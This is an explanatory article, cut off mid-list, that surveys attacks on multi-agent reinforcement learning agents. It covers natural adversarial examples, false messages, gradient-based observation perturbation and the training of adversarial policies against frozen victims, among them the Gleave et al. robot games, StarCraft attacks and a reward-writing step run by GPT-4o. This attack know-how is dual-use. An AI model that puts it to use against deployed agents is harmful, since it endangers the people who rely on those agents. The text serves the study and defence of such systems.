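# Natural adversarial examples and malicious communications in multi-agent learning systems

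## Agents that learn together, and five ways to attack them

Multi-agent learning systems are groups of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in shared surroundings. The agents might be simulated robots in a match, cars at a crossing, or sensors reporting to a traffic light. What happens to one agent depends partly on what the others do, so an attacker who controls one agent can harm another without tampering with its sensors or code. The attacker can steer the victim into a legal situation that it handles badly, called a natural adversarial example, or send it a false or manipulative message, called a malicious communication. *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on such systems by Standen, Kim and Szabo, uses both terms. A journal version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025.

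### One junction, three kinds of reward

Suppose two self-driving cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. Each can go or wait. A car that crosses alone scores 1, a car that waits scores 0, and if both go they collide and score −10 each. Each car learns its driving rule by reinforcement learning instead of following one written by hand. It tries actions and receives scores, called rewards, and an algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever led to higher totals. The learned rule is called the car's policy, and is usually a neural network that turns what the car observes into an action.

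The best policy depends on what the other car does. If the other car goes with probability p, the average reward is 1 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 1 − 11p for going and 0 for waiting. Going is better than waiting only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. A car that trained among cautious drivers, who go 2% of the time, will learn to go and will average 0.78 per crossing. Among drivers who go half the time, the same policy averages −4.5.

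These scores make the setting mixed, since each car does better by going first but both lose from a crash. If one taxi company owns both cars and rewards each with the sum of the two scores, the setting is cooperative. If the cars are racing for a single passenger and whatever one gains the other loses, the setting is competitive and zero-sum. A game between two teams is also mixed, because teammates receive identical rewards while the two teams' rewards are opposed.

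*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) makes a related distinction between closed, cooperative systems, such as a team of agents designed for one task, and open systems, where agents with possibly competing objectives meet. An attacker can enter an open system by taking part in it, but must first take control of a member to enter a closed one.

### The stochastic game

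One model covers all three settings. Shapley introduced it in 1953 under the name of stochastic game, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as

G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

- N is the set of agents, here the two cars.
- S is the set of states. A state records where both cars are and how fast they are moving.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: go or wait. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a.
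- T gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the joint action a.
- Rᵢ is the reward function of agent i, which depends on s, a and s′.
- γ is a discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.

A policy πᵢ assigns a probability to each of agent i's actions in each state. The value of a state to agent i is its expected discounted total from there on:

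Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ], summed over the time steps t.

With a single agent, this is the Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding agents changes only two things: the single action becomes a joint action, and each agent gets its own reward. But every Vᵢ then depends on all the agents' policies, which makes the multi-agent case difficult.

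In this model each car sees the whole state. If a hedge hides the side road, the right model is the partially observable stochastic game, which adds Oᵢ and Z. Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and Z gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action leads to a new state. Each agent's policy can then use only that agent's own history of observations and actions. Messages need no extra terms, because sending one is an action in Aᵢ and receiving one is part of an observation in Oᵢ.

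A small example from Garrido-Merchán shows how much honest messages can help. Someone is trapped behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private hint that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and −20 if they split up. A planner who saw both hints would average 6. Rescuers who cannot compare hints do best by ignoring them and always entering the same door, for an average of 0. If the penalty for splitting up is only 2, they should each follow their own hint, and they average 5.36. A channel that let them pool their hints would therefore raise their average by 6 points with the larger penalty and by 0.64 with the smaller one. A team that has come to depend on such a channel could lose that benefit if someone lies on it.

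### Why a shared reward leaves no room for an adversary

Researchers often model cooperative teams as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a Dec-POMDP as a partially observable stochastic game in which every agent gets the same reward (R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ).

A saboteur aims to lower the victim's total reward, so in the simplest case its reward is the negative of the victim's, R₂ = −R₁. But this model requires R₂ = R₁, and both can hold only if every reward is zero. The model also rules out weaker forms of hostility, because any policy that lowers the victim's total by five points lowers the saboteur's by five points too. Garrido-Merchán proves a related result, that when a team plays an optimal joint policy, no member can gain by departing from it. A gain for one member would be a gain for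 all, so the policy would not have been optimal.

Teams with a shared reward can still do badly. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two independent learners settle on a convention worth 4 although one worth 10 is available, because trying the better convention tends to lower their reward while the partner is still experimenting. This coordination failure benefits nobody.

A Dec-POMDP can include, as part of the traffic, a faulty car that always goes, because the transition rule T can account for any agent whose behaviour is fixed. But it cannot represent an agent that chooses its policy in order to do damage. Standen and colleagues therefore list the Dec-POMDP as unable to represent any of their five kinds of attack. They also note that some attack papers use it anyway, and that the most common model in the wider literature on attacking reinforcement learning is the plain Markov decision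 process, which has one agent and no adversary.

### Five routes to the same crash

Standen and colleagues classify attacks by the means the attacker uses and consider only attacks made after training, while the agents are operating. The table applies their five categories to the junction.

| Route | At the junction | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | The victim's policy chooses "wait" and the attacker makes the car go | Control of the link between the policy and the wheels |
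| Observation perturbation | The attacker edits the camera image so that an approaching car disappears | Access to the sensor, or to something in its view |
| Communication perturbation | Another car sends "I am going" and the attacker changes it to "I am waiting" | A position on the network between the two cars |
| Malicious communication | The attacker's own car announces an ambulance that does not exist, and the victim gives way | A car and a radio |
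| Natural adversarial example | The attacker's car creeps towards the line at a legal speed, and the victim, which never met such a slow car in training, waits indefinitely | A car |

Of the five attacks, only malicious communications and natural adversarial examples use actions that every driver can already take. They also match the two ways Schroeder de Witt says agents affect one another, through direct channels and through changes to a shared environment.

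The same distinction appears in the formal models. A stochastic game can already represent a lying or obstructive driver as another agent in N with its own reward. To model tampering, Standen and colleagues add to the partially observable game a function vᵢ that rewrites agent i's observation or action after the game has produced it. Further terms set when the attack happens, how large the change may be and, for observations, which elements it alters. Whether a model needs vᵢ is a decent test of whether an attack is tampering or participation.

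The categories in the table overlap. An incoming message is part of an observation, so altering it is arguably an observation perturbation too. An attacker who completely rewrites a message does nearly the same thing as one who sends a new false message, except that the rewritten message still appears to come from a trusted agent. For that reason, Standen and colleagues suspect that defences will do better against malicious communications than against altered ones, though they cite no experiment that compares the two. Standen, Kim and Szabo keep the distinction in a later paper, *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), which studies an attacker who intercepts and alters some of the messages reaching a single agent, and treats the injection of new messages as a separate problem.

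Other surveys classify attacks differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts them by the part of the learning process they target: state, action, reward or model. This works well for a single learner, but it would probably group an edited camera image, a false radio message and a slow car together as attacks on the state, without distinguishing who could carry out each one.

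### What the attacker knows, and why the victim stands still

Attackers also differ in how much they can find out about the victim. A white-box attacker has the network itself and can calculate which change to an input would do the most harm. A grey-box attacker can feed the network inputs and read its outputs, but cannot look inside it. A black-box attacker sees only how the victim behaves.

Papers use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box differently, so it helps to check what a given paper means. Standen and colleagues sort attacks into white-box, black-box and those that need no information, such as adding random noise to actions or rotating the camera image, with no grey-box category. Their black-box group includes at least one attack that works by querying the victim.

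How much access an attack requires matters because access is often the hardest thing for a real attacker to get. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that black-box attacks on observations have generally relied on a surrogate, a stand-in policy that the attacker trains on recorded pairs of observations and actions, hoping that whatever fools the copy will fool the original. The paper's own Misalign attack needs less information and matched or beat imitation-based attacks in several tasks, but the attacker must still be able to alter what the agents observe. The attacker in *SUB PLAY*, which concerns policies trained to beat a team, cannot do this. This attacker is roughly in the position of an ordinary participant, who can play against the team, sees part of the environment, and knows how many opponents there are.

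Most studies of attacks by participants make one more assumption: the victim has finished learning, and its policy stays frozen while the attacker trains against it. The reason is largely mathematical. Let π be the frozen policy of the victim, a an action of the attacker and b an action of the victim. From the attacker's side, the world moves according to

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the victim's actions b.

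Because the transition rule T′ now includes the victim's policy π, the attacker faces a single-agent Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán shows that the optimal policy for this process is exactly a best response to the victim. The attacker can therefore use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and needs only to interact with the victim. If the victim has a memory that the attacker cannot see, the problem becomes partially observable but still has only one agent. If the victim keeps learning, π changes from episode to episode, so T′ changes too, and the algorithm's usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

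Training an attacker against a frozen victim also measures how good the victim's policy is on its own, because the attacker is looking for the best response to it. A score against familiar partners can't measure this, since it also depends on how well the partners play. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state zero-sum game in which one fixed pair of policies earns the first player 6.71, but the most that player could guarantee against an opponent who responds as well as possible is 4.74. The higher figure depends on the opponent playing badly.

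Freezing the victim is a fair model of a product that ships with a fixed network, but we can learn little from it about a victim that would notice its losses and adapt. Further learning is not a sure remedy, because, as Standen and colleagues warn, an agent that learns during an attack is learning from data the attacker has influenced. A separate literature covers attacks on agents in training. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which is part of that literature, describes earlier attacks that corrupt the reward before the agent receives it, or the action before it reaches the environment.

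### How much evidence the survey had

Standen and colleagues found 350 papers by searching ten conferences from 2010 onwards and adding papers that cited three well-known papers. They kept those that studied attacks made after training or defences against such attacks, included experiments, and ran to at least five pages. That left 85 papers, of which 57 remained after a final round of data extraction.

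Two of those concern malicious communications. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team to communicate through a learned channel, using signals the agents develop during training, then froze the team and trained a self-interested agent to communicate with it. Qu and colleagues had colluding vehicles send data to a controller of traffic signals. In both studies the attacker maximised its own reward and had only black-box information. Neither study used broadcast, in which every agent hears every message, although Standen and colleagues call it the most common arrangement. They expect a broadcast lie to be highly effective because it reaches everyone at once, which is sensible but was still a guess in 2023.

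The other routes specific to groups had received little more study. The survey cites two papers on altering messages in transit, one of which attacks an object-recognition system and involves no reinforcement learning. It cites six on natural adversarial examples, which it ranks as the most feasible route and the least effective. Its longest list by far covers attacks that alter observations, nearly all of them against a single agent.

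## What makes an adversarial example natural

Attacks that alter an agent's observations come from research on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. The altered picture is an engineered adversarial example, as opposed to a natural one.

### A small change, chosen by the gradient

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and gives a probability to each possible label. Its loss J(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network, with weights θ, gives less probability to the correct label y. Training works out how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels and adjust them to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into the fast gradient sign method:

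1. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry and multiply it by a small number ε. The result is the change η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).
3. Give the network x + η instead of x.

No pixel changes by more than ε, but nearly all of the changes increase the loss at the same time. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

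Goodfellow and colleagues think this works because networks behave like linear functions. Suppose a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, giving a score of w · x. If each input can change by at most ε, the change that raises the score most is ε · sign(w). The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the derivation and describes this explanation as the generally accepted one at the time.

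The method also works on agents that act. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used it on policies that play four Atari games from the screen image. Policies from all three learning algorithms they tried were vulnerable, though those from two of the algorithms were more resistant. But this attacker has to alter the image before the policy receives it, and as Standen and colleagues point out, it did so at every time step.

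### Three meanings of "natural"

Researchers call an adversarial example natural in at least three senses, and only one of them involves another agent.

The best-known natural adversarial examples are unmodified photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 pictures of ordinary things in 200 categories. They downloaded candidates from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of a standard network, ResNet-50. They discarded any picture that either version classified correctly or whose correct label received more than 15% confidence from either version, then chose clear images from the rest by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of the test set correctly, while the graduate students who built the set got about 90% right. Classifiers labelled various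 pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

An earlier paper, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016), used nearly the same phrase more narrowly, for a misclassified photograph that an imperceptible change would correct. The definition Hendrycks and colleagues use doesn't involve such changes.

ImageNet-A is now mostly of historical interest. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scores 92.6% on it, slightly above the human estimate, without training on ImageNet's labels. In *IronViT* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues measured 90.24% for a version about a sixth the size. The photographs haven't changed, so whether one is an adversarial example depends on the model classifying it.

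Unmodified images still caused many errors in 2025. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that handle both images and text on 100 medical images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5 did best of the models on the rare images with 43.9%, while three medical students averaged 83.0%. The models tended to report the usual anatomy. When a patient had a single fused kidney, they reported two kidneys 96% of the time. Within one family of models, going from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on the rare images only from 25.0% to 25.9%.

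In a second sense, a natural example is a realistic picture made by a generative model. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) used a program to evolve text prompts over eight generations, keeping those whose pictures most often fooled a classifier while still resembling the intended animal. Their sample prompt is "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", so "natural" is meant loosely here. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, correctly classified 38.25% of the resulting images when choosing among ten animals.

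Jia and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened against engineered changes. These scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, worse than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had likewise found that training on engineered examples lowered accuracy on their photographs. An agent with good defences against small calculated changes may therefore not be safe from unusual but genuine situations.

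In the remaining sense, the one that matters for groups of agents, a natural adversarial example is a situation that another agent brings about by acting. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced this version of the problem for simulated robots that compete with one another. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but cannot edit anyone else's orders, so in both cases the victim's observations are accurate.

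A photograph can be an adversarial example without an attacker; someone only has to notice that the model gets it wrong. With a generated image, someone has to search for the prompt and give the resulting image to the model. The situations Gleave and colleagues describe require another agent in the environment, but that agent need not intend any harm.

### A small ball or the reachable states

The formal difference lies in what the attacker is allowed to search. Write obs(s) for what the victim observes in state s, and let x = obs(s) be its true observation now. The engineered attacker chooses a false observation x̃ from a small box around x, usually called a ball:

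B(x, ε) = { x̃ : |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i }

The natural attacker cannot choose an observation directly. It chooses a policy α for its own agent, and the game does the rest. If the victim plays π, the attacker can search

R(π) = { s′ : some policy α reaches s′ with positive probability against π }

and the victim then receives obs(s′), its ordinary observation of the new state. The set R(π) has no limit on distance, so a state in it may look nothing like the present one. But the attacker has to get there by legal moves, and since the victim is moving too, some states are out of reach unless the victim helps.

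The two limits can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever a score passes a threshold. The score is the sum of 24 inputs, each weighted by 0.5, and is currently 1.0 below the threshold. An engineered perturbation with ε = 0.05 can shift every input, which raises the score by 24 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.6, so the robot keeps going. Suppose instead that three of the inputs describe another agent's position, and that agent can legally move each of them by 1.0. This raises the score by 3 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5, so the robot stops.

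Each of those three shifts is 20 times larger than the engineered attacker's limit, but the moving agent cannot affect the other 21 inputs. If the robot had 24,000 inputs with the same weights, the engineered attack would move the score by 600, while the natural one would still move it by 1.5. Which attacker is stronger therefore depends on how many inputs the engineered one can alter and how far the natural one can shift the few it affects.

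Engineered changes and legal moves also differ in what counts as a mistake. An engineered change leaves the world as it was, so the right action stays the same and any harmful change of action is an error. A legal move changes the world and may change the right action too. A striker scores less against a good goalkeeper, but that doesn't show that the striker has a flaw. To call a state a natural adversarial example, we need to know that the victim does badly in it and that a better policy would have done well. The difference between their results is called regret, and it can be measured, at least roughly.

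### Is a trained opponent natural?

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for 20 million time steps to beat one victim. It seems odd to call the resulting behavior natural, since an ordinary opponent would never act that way and an ordinary game might never reach the states it produces.

The observations are natural even though, as the objection says, the search for them is not. The same is true of ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 remained after filtering with the two networks, and they kept 80 after further sorting. Those 80 photographs are unaltered, though nobody would have come across them as a set by chance.

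The search also accounts for most of an attack's success. Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp, which is strange behavior for a victim to see. In two of the three kinds of game where they report this comparison, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, although in a penalty shoot-out they won as often as 30% to 50%. Strangeness alone was usually not enough, and an adversarial policy, which is trained to steer a particular victim into situations it handles badly, did far better.

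"Natural" here means possible under the rules, whether or not the situation is likely. If a bad state almost never comes up in ordinary play and nobody is looking for it, a designer might reasonably ignore it. The same state is a serious problem once somebody has a reason to look for it and can practise against a copy of the victim.

### The robot that froze

Some bad states are easy to reach by accident, even when it took an attacker to discover them. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple simulated world in which a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The human can't touch the robot, the boxes or the cart, so it can affect the robot only by being seen.

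The robot's input is about a dozen numbers giving the exact positions of everything and how many boxes each agent is holding, so poor perception can't explain its failures. The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 per time step, so its maximum score is just under 6. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who took random actions. They then froze each robot and trained three humans against it, rewarding them with the negative of the robot's score.

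Every robot scored close to the maximum with the random human, but average scores fell by up to 126% with the trained humans. (A fall of more than 100% is possible because the time penalty can make the total negative.) The trained human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map, and when it did, the robot typically stopped moving until time ran out. Humans trained against one robot often lowered another robot's scores too, and in one case lowered them more than humans trained against that robot directly.

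The human's position is irrelevant to the task, but training never reduced the weights on those inputs to zero, so the human could still affect the robots' actions, much like the three inputs in the calculation above. The human in training also picked a new random direction at every step and so mostly stayed near the start. As a result, the robots had rarely seen anyone in the positions the attacker chose.

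Lim and Soh therefore trained new robots with a human who covered much more of the map by picking a direction and keeping to it for 5 to 15 steps. The effect nearly disappeared. The lowest average score in any pairing was 5.27, compared with about 5.6 when the human was harmless. The weights on the human's position were still not zero, so these robots had apparently learned to respond properly to a person in any position.

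This is encouraging, but Lim and Soh do not say whether they trained new attackers against the new robots or reused the old ones. If they reused the old ones, the new robots may have weak spots that nobody has looked for. Lim and Soh also warn that covering the whole range of observations in training may be impossible in a more complicated world.

Lim and Soh trained the human to do harm, so it is not quite right to call this a failure without a hostile agent, as people sometimes do. But the failure doesn't require hostility, since someone waiting for a bus at the wrong corner would also make the robot freeze.

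### Searching a football pitch for mistakes

Researchers can also look for failures without training an attacker. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this for TiZero, a set of policies trained at large scale for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, rearranges the players and the ball and checks whether some other policy would have done better from the same position.

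For a given starting position, let V(A, B) be the average result for team A against team B, counting 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does and 0 if nobody scores. TiZero's true regret is V(best, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero), where "best" is an optimal policy. Nobody has an optimal football policy, so MADRID uses 51 stand-ins: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. The estimate for a stand-in R is

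V(R, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

The estimate is 1 if R scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero cannot score against itself. It can also reach 1 when R doesn't score but TiZero, playing R's side, concedes a goal. An optimal policy would do at least as well as R, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from chance variation between games.

The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups positions by the cell the ball is in. For every cell and every stand-in, it stores the position with the highest regret found so far. It then repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and plays from there four times for each pair of teams. Each trial lasts up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full game. The new position replaces the one stored for its cell if its regret is higher. The method needs no gradients and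 no access to the internals of TiZero's network.

The stand-ins did slightly worse than TiZero from random positions. But a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero in around 90% of the positions MADRID found, and stand-ins scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. TiZero made some basic mistakes, such as passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and preferred blocking to tackling, so an opponent who walked with the ball could get past three defenders and score.

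None of the stand-ins had trained to exploit the finished TiZero, so these failures occurred without a hostile agent. But MADRID can place the players anywhere, and a legal position can still lie outside the reachable set R(π) because no opponent could get TiZero to line up that way in a real match. Samvelyan and colleagues show that TiZero errs in these positions, but not that an opponent could bring them about. The walking opponent is probably the most worrying discovery, since any opponent can slow down. The recorded regrets may also be a little too high, because the search always keeps the largest average of four noisy games, and some of those averages will be high by chance.

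Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), which includes this work, also describes MAESTRO, a training method that looks for combinations of opponent and environment in which a learner has high regret. The worst combination can differ from the pairing of the opponent and environment that are each hardest on average, so a designer who tests opponents and environments separately could miss it.

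### The most feasible route, and perhaps the weakest

Standen and colleagues rank natural adversarial examples as the most feasible and least effective of their five routes. They also call them the most difficult, because the attacker must find a state that the victim never encountered in training and to which its training does not generalise. They note that a victim can escape such attacks by improving in general, as well as through specific defences.

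The claim about feasibility is hard to dispute, although the attacker usually needs an environment to train in. The claim about difficulty looks weaker, because Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for less than 3% of the time steps their victims had used. Lim and Soh's attackers needed as many steps as the robots did, but the experiment was small.

Effectiveness is the most doubtful part, because Standen and colleagues argue for it without testing the five kinds of attack on the same victim. Some evidence supports them. The robots that trained with a human who wandered more lost their weakness without any special defence, and image models seem to have overcome ImageNet-A largely by getting better at recognising images. But much larger models still failed on rare anatomy, and a robot that freezes for the rest of an episode has failed about as badly as it can. If general improvement reliably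 removed such weaknesses, the strongest agents should be the hardest to beat in this way, but Samvelyan and colleagues cite an adversarial policy that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, while losing easily to human amateurs.

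## How an opponent learns to make a trained agent fail

Gleave and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to produce their adversarial policies. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete, stopped one from learning any further, and trained an opponent against it until the opponent won. Most later attacks by opponents are variations on this method.

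### Folding the victim into the environment

The victims were agents released by Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI. They had trained by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Self-play should make a policy hard to exploit, because an agent with an obvious weakness should eventually meet a version of its opponent that exploits it. But self-play often stops short of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. If training reached an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, no opponent could do better against the victim than the victim's own training partner.

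Write α for the attacker and ν for the victim. Freezing the victim's policy π_ν leaves the attacker with a single-agent problem, in which the victim is part of the transition rule. The victim's action a_ν disappears into the attacker's reward in the same way:

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′), where a_ν is drawn from π_ν(· | s)

The attacker doesn't know π_ν, so it has to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the same algorithm that had trained the victims. PPO repeats three steps:

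1. Play a batch of moves against the frozen victim.
2. Estimate the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better things went than the attacker expected in that state.
3. Adjust the network to raise the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability by more than 20% in one round, which keeps the learning stable.

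The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It received no separate reward for confusing the victim. Training took 20 million time steps, under 3% of what the victims had needed, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues tried this in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, two robots, humanoid in the first game and four-legged in the second, meet in a ring, and the first to fall loses. Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no camera images.

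The trained attacker won 86% of games against the runner without standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in goal also stayed on the ground, and did better than ordinary goalkeepers against the typical kicker.

In Sumo Humans, a player who falls loses immediately, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also performed poorly in Sumo Ants.

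The 86% win rate comes from the best of five training runs and may overstate how well the method works. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained attackers the same way for comparison, and those attackers won only about 52% of games in You Shall Not Pass.

Even so, the particular posture matters, since opponents that simply lay limp almost never won this game.

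### Blinding the runner

The attacker might win by misleading the runner or by getting in its way. To find out which, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from the runner. They replaced the part of the runner's input that describes the attacker with a fixed, typical starting position, and left the runner's network unchanged.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
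|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% or less |

The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. The test also shows that these losses were errors, because a better policy was available: the same runner won 99% of the time once it stopped reacting to its opponent. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with extra information because it could always ignore it, which the runner's network could not do.

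Gleave (2020) later compared the results to rock-paper-scissors in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. The normal runner does better against ordinary blockers and the blinded runner does better against the attacker, so neither is stronger overall. This is surprising in a game like football or sumo, where professionals reliably beat amateurs. It may also explain why self-play didn't remove the weakness, since self-play works best when players can be ranked from weakest to strongest and beating the current opponent means moving up the ranking.

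Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 internal values from the victims' networks at each time step, and fitted a statistical model to the values seen in games against one ordinary opponent. Under this model, the victims' values were least likely in games against the attacker. But they were almost as unlikely against an opponent moving at random, which rarely won outside the penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, even other ordinary opponents produced values as unlikely as the random one did. Unusual internal activity seems to accompany these failures but not to be enough to cause them.

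### How much of the input the attacker controls

If the attack works through the victim's observations, it should work better when the attacker controls more of them. An opponent's joints account for 24 numbers in a humanoid's input and 15 in an ant's, and the attack was much weaker in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues take this as support for the idea, but the two bodies also differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple, whatever it observes.

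Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, made a cleaner comparison. In their game Simple Push, a defender and an aggressor move around two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the target. The standard attack found no adversarial policy in the plain game. They then added a channel on which each player could send one of 50 signals that had no effect on movement, and the attack succeeded. (The attacker was now sending messages as well as moving, so this was partly a malicious communication.)

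The attacker's role also mattered. A hostile defender earned almost twice as much as the ordinary defender after the same amount of training, while a hostile aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match the ordinary one. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender has the advantage because the aggressor must watch it to work out where the target is, and so can be misled. A victim's reliance on watching its opponent may matter as much as the number of inputs involved.

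The researchers also attacked victims in Laser Tag, a simple grid game. On average, the attackers needed just under 15 million steps to start beating victims that had trained for 25 million, and some victims resisted. The 3% figure from the robot games is therefore not a general rule for how much training an attack needs.

### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

Maximising its own reward makes an attacker harmful only if the two sides' rewards are opposed. In the strategy game StarCraft II, training often includes rewards for things like gathering resources. An attacker can collect these without hurting the victim at all. Guo and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

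J = V_α − V_ν

where V_α is the attacker's expected total reward and V_ν is the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game V_ν = −V_α, so J = 2V_α and nothing changes. In other games the attacker now gains by making the victim do worse. A second network estimates V_ν from the attacker's side of the game, which means that the attacker has to know the victim's rewards as they come in. Guo and colleagues consider this reasonable, because players can usually see the score.

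The new attacker won 98% of its StarCraft II games, compared with 31% for the original method, but it seems to have won largely by playing well. Blinding the victim raised the share of games the victim won or drew from 2% to only 24%. The blinded victim was still competent, since it won or drew 98% of its games against an attacker trained by the original method.

In Sumo Ants, the new attacker learned to jump out of the ring. Under the rules Guo and colleagues used, a match is a draw if a player falls without touching its opponent, so the victim rarely had a chance to win. (Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule in their experiments.) Blinding the victim made almost no difference. A better policy could not have helped the victim much, so this is a flaw in the game, not a natural adversarial example.

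An attacker can't always observe the victim's reward or take part in its game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with attackers that take no part in the victim's task. An attacker's reward rises when it sees the victim damaged or delayed, and a network with memory estimates that reward from the part of the scene the attacker can see. In a driving simulator, these attackers cut the victim's success rate by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection.

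### Better information and better rewards

An attacker can learn faster if it can observe the victim's internal computations. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained attackers against 20 players of simulated football. At every time step, some attackers also received the probabilities the victim gave to each action and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing. Others received the activity in the last layer of the victim's network, and a third group received all of this information. The victim's estimate is useful because, in a zero-sum game, the attacker's prospects are roughly the negative of that estimate.

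All three groups of attackers with inside information did better than attackers without it. The best group did as well after 5 million training steps as the uninformed attackers did after 50 million. Casper and colleagues argue that inside information mostly helps defenders, since developers have full access to their own agents and outsiders usually don't. Defenders keep this advantage only as long as the network stays private.

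Other researchers have changed what the attacker is rewarded for. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for making the victim act differently from how it would act if the attacker were not there. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write the reward. Their system, ARCS, works in two stages:

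1. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and writes four candidate reward functions as code. Each one trains an attacker for a short time. GPT-4o then reads the training statistics, picks the best candidate and writes four more based on it. The process settled within four rounds.
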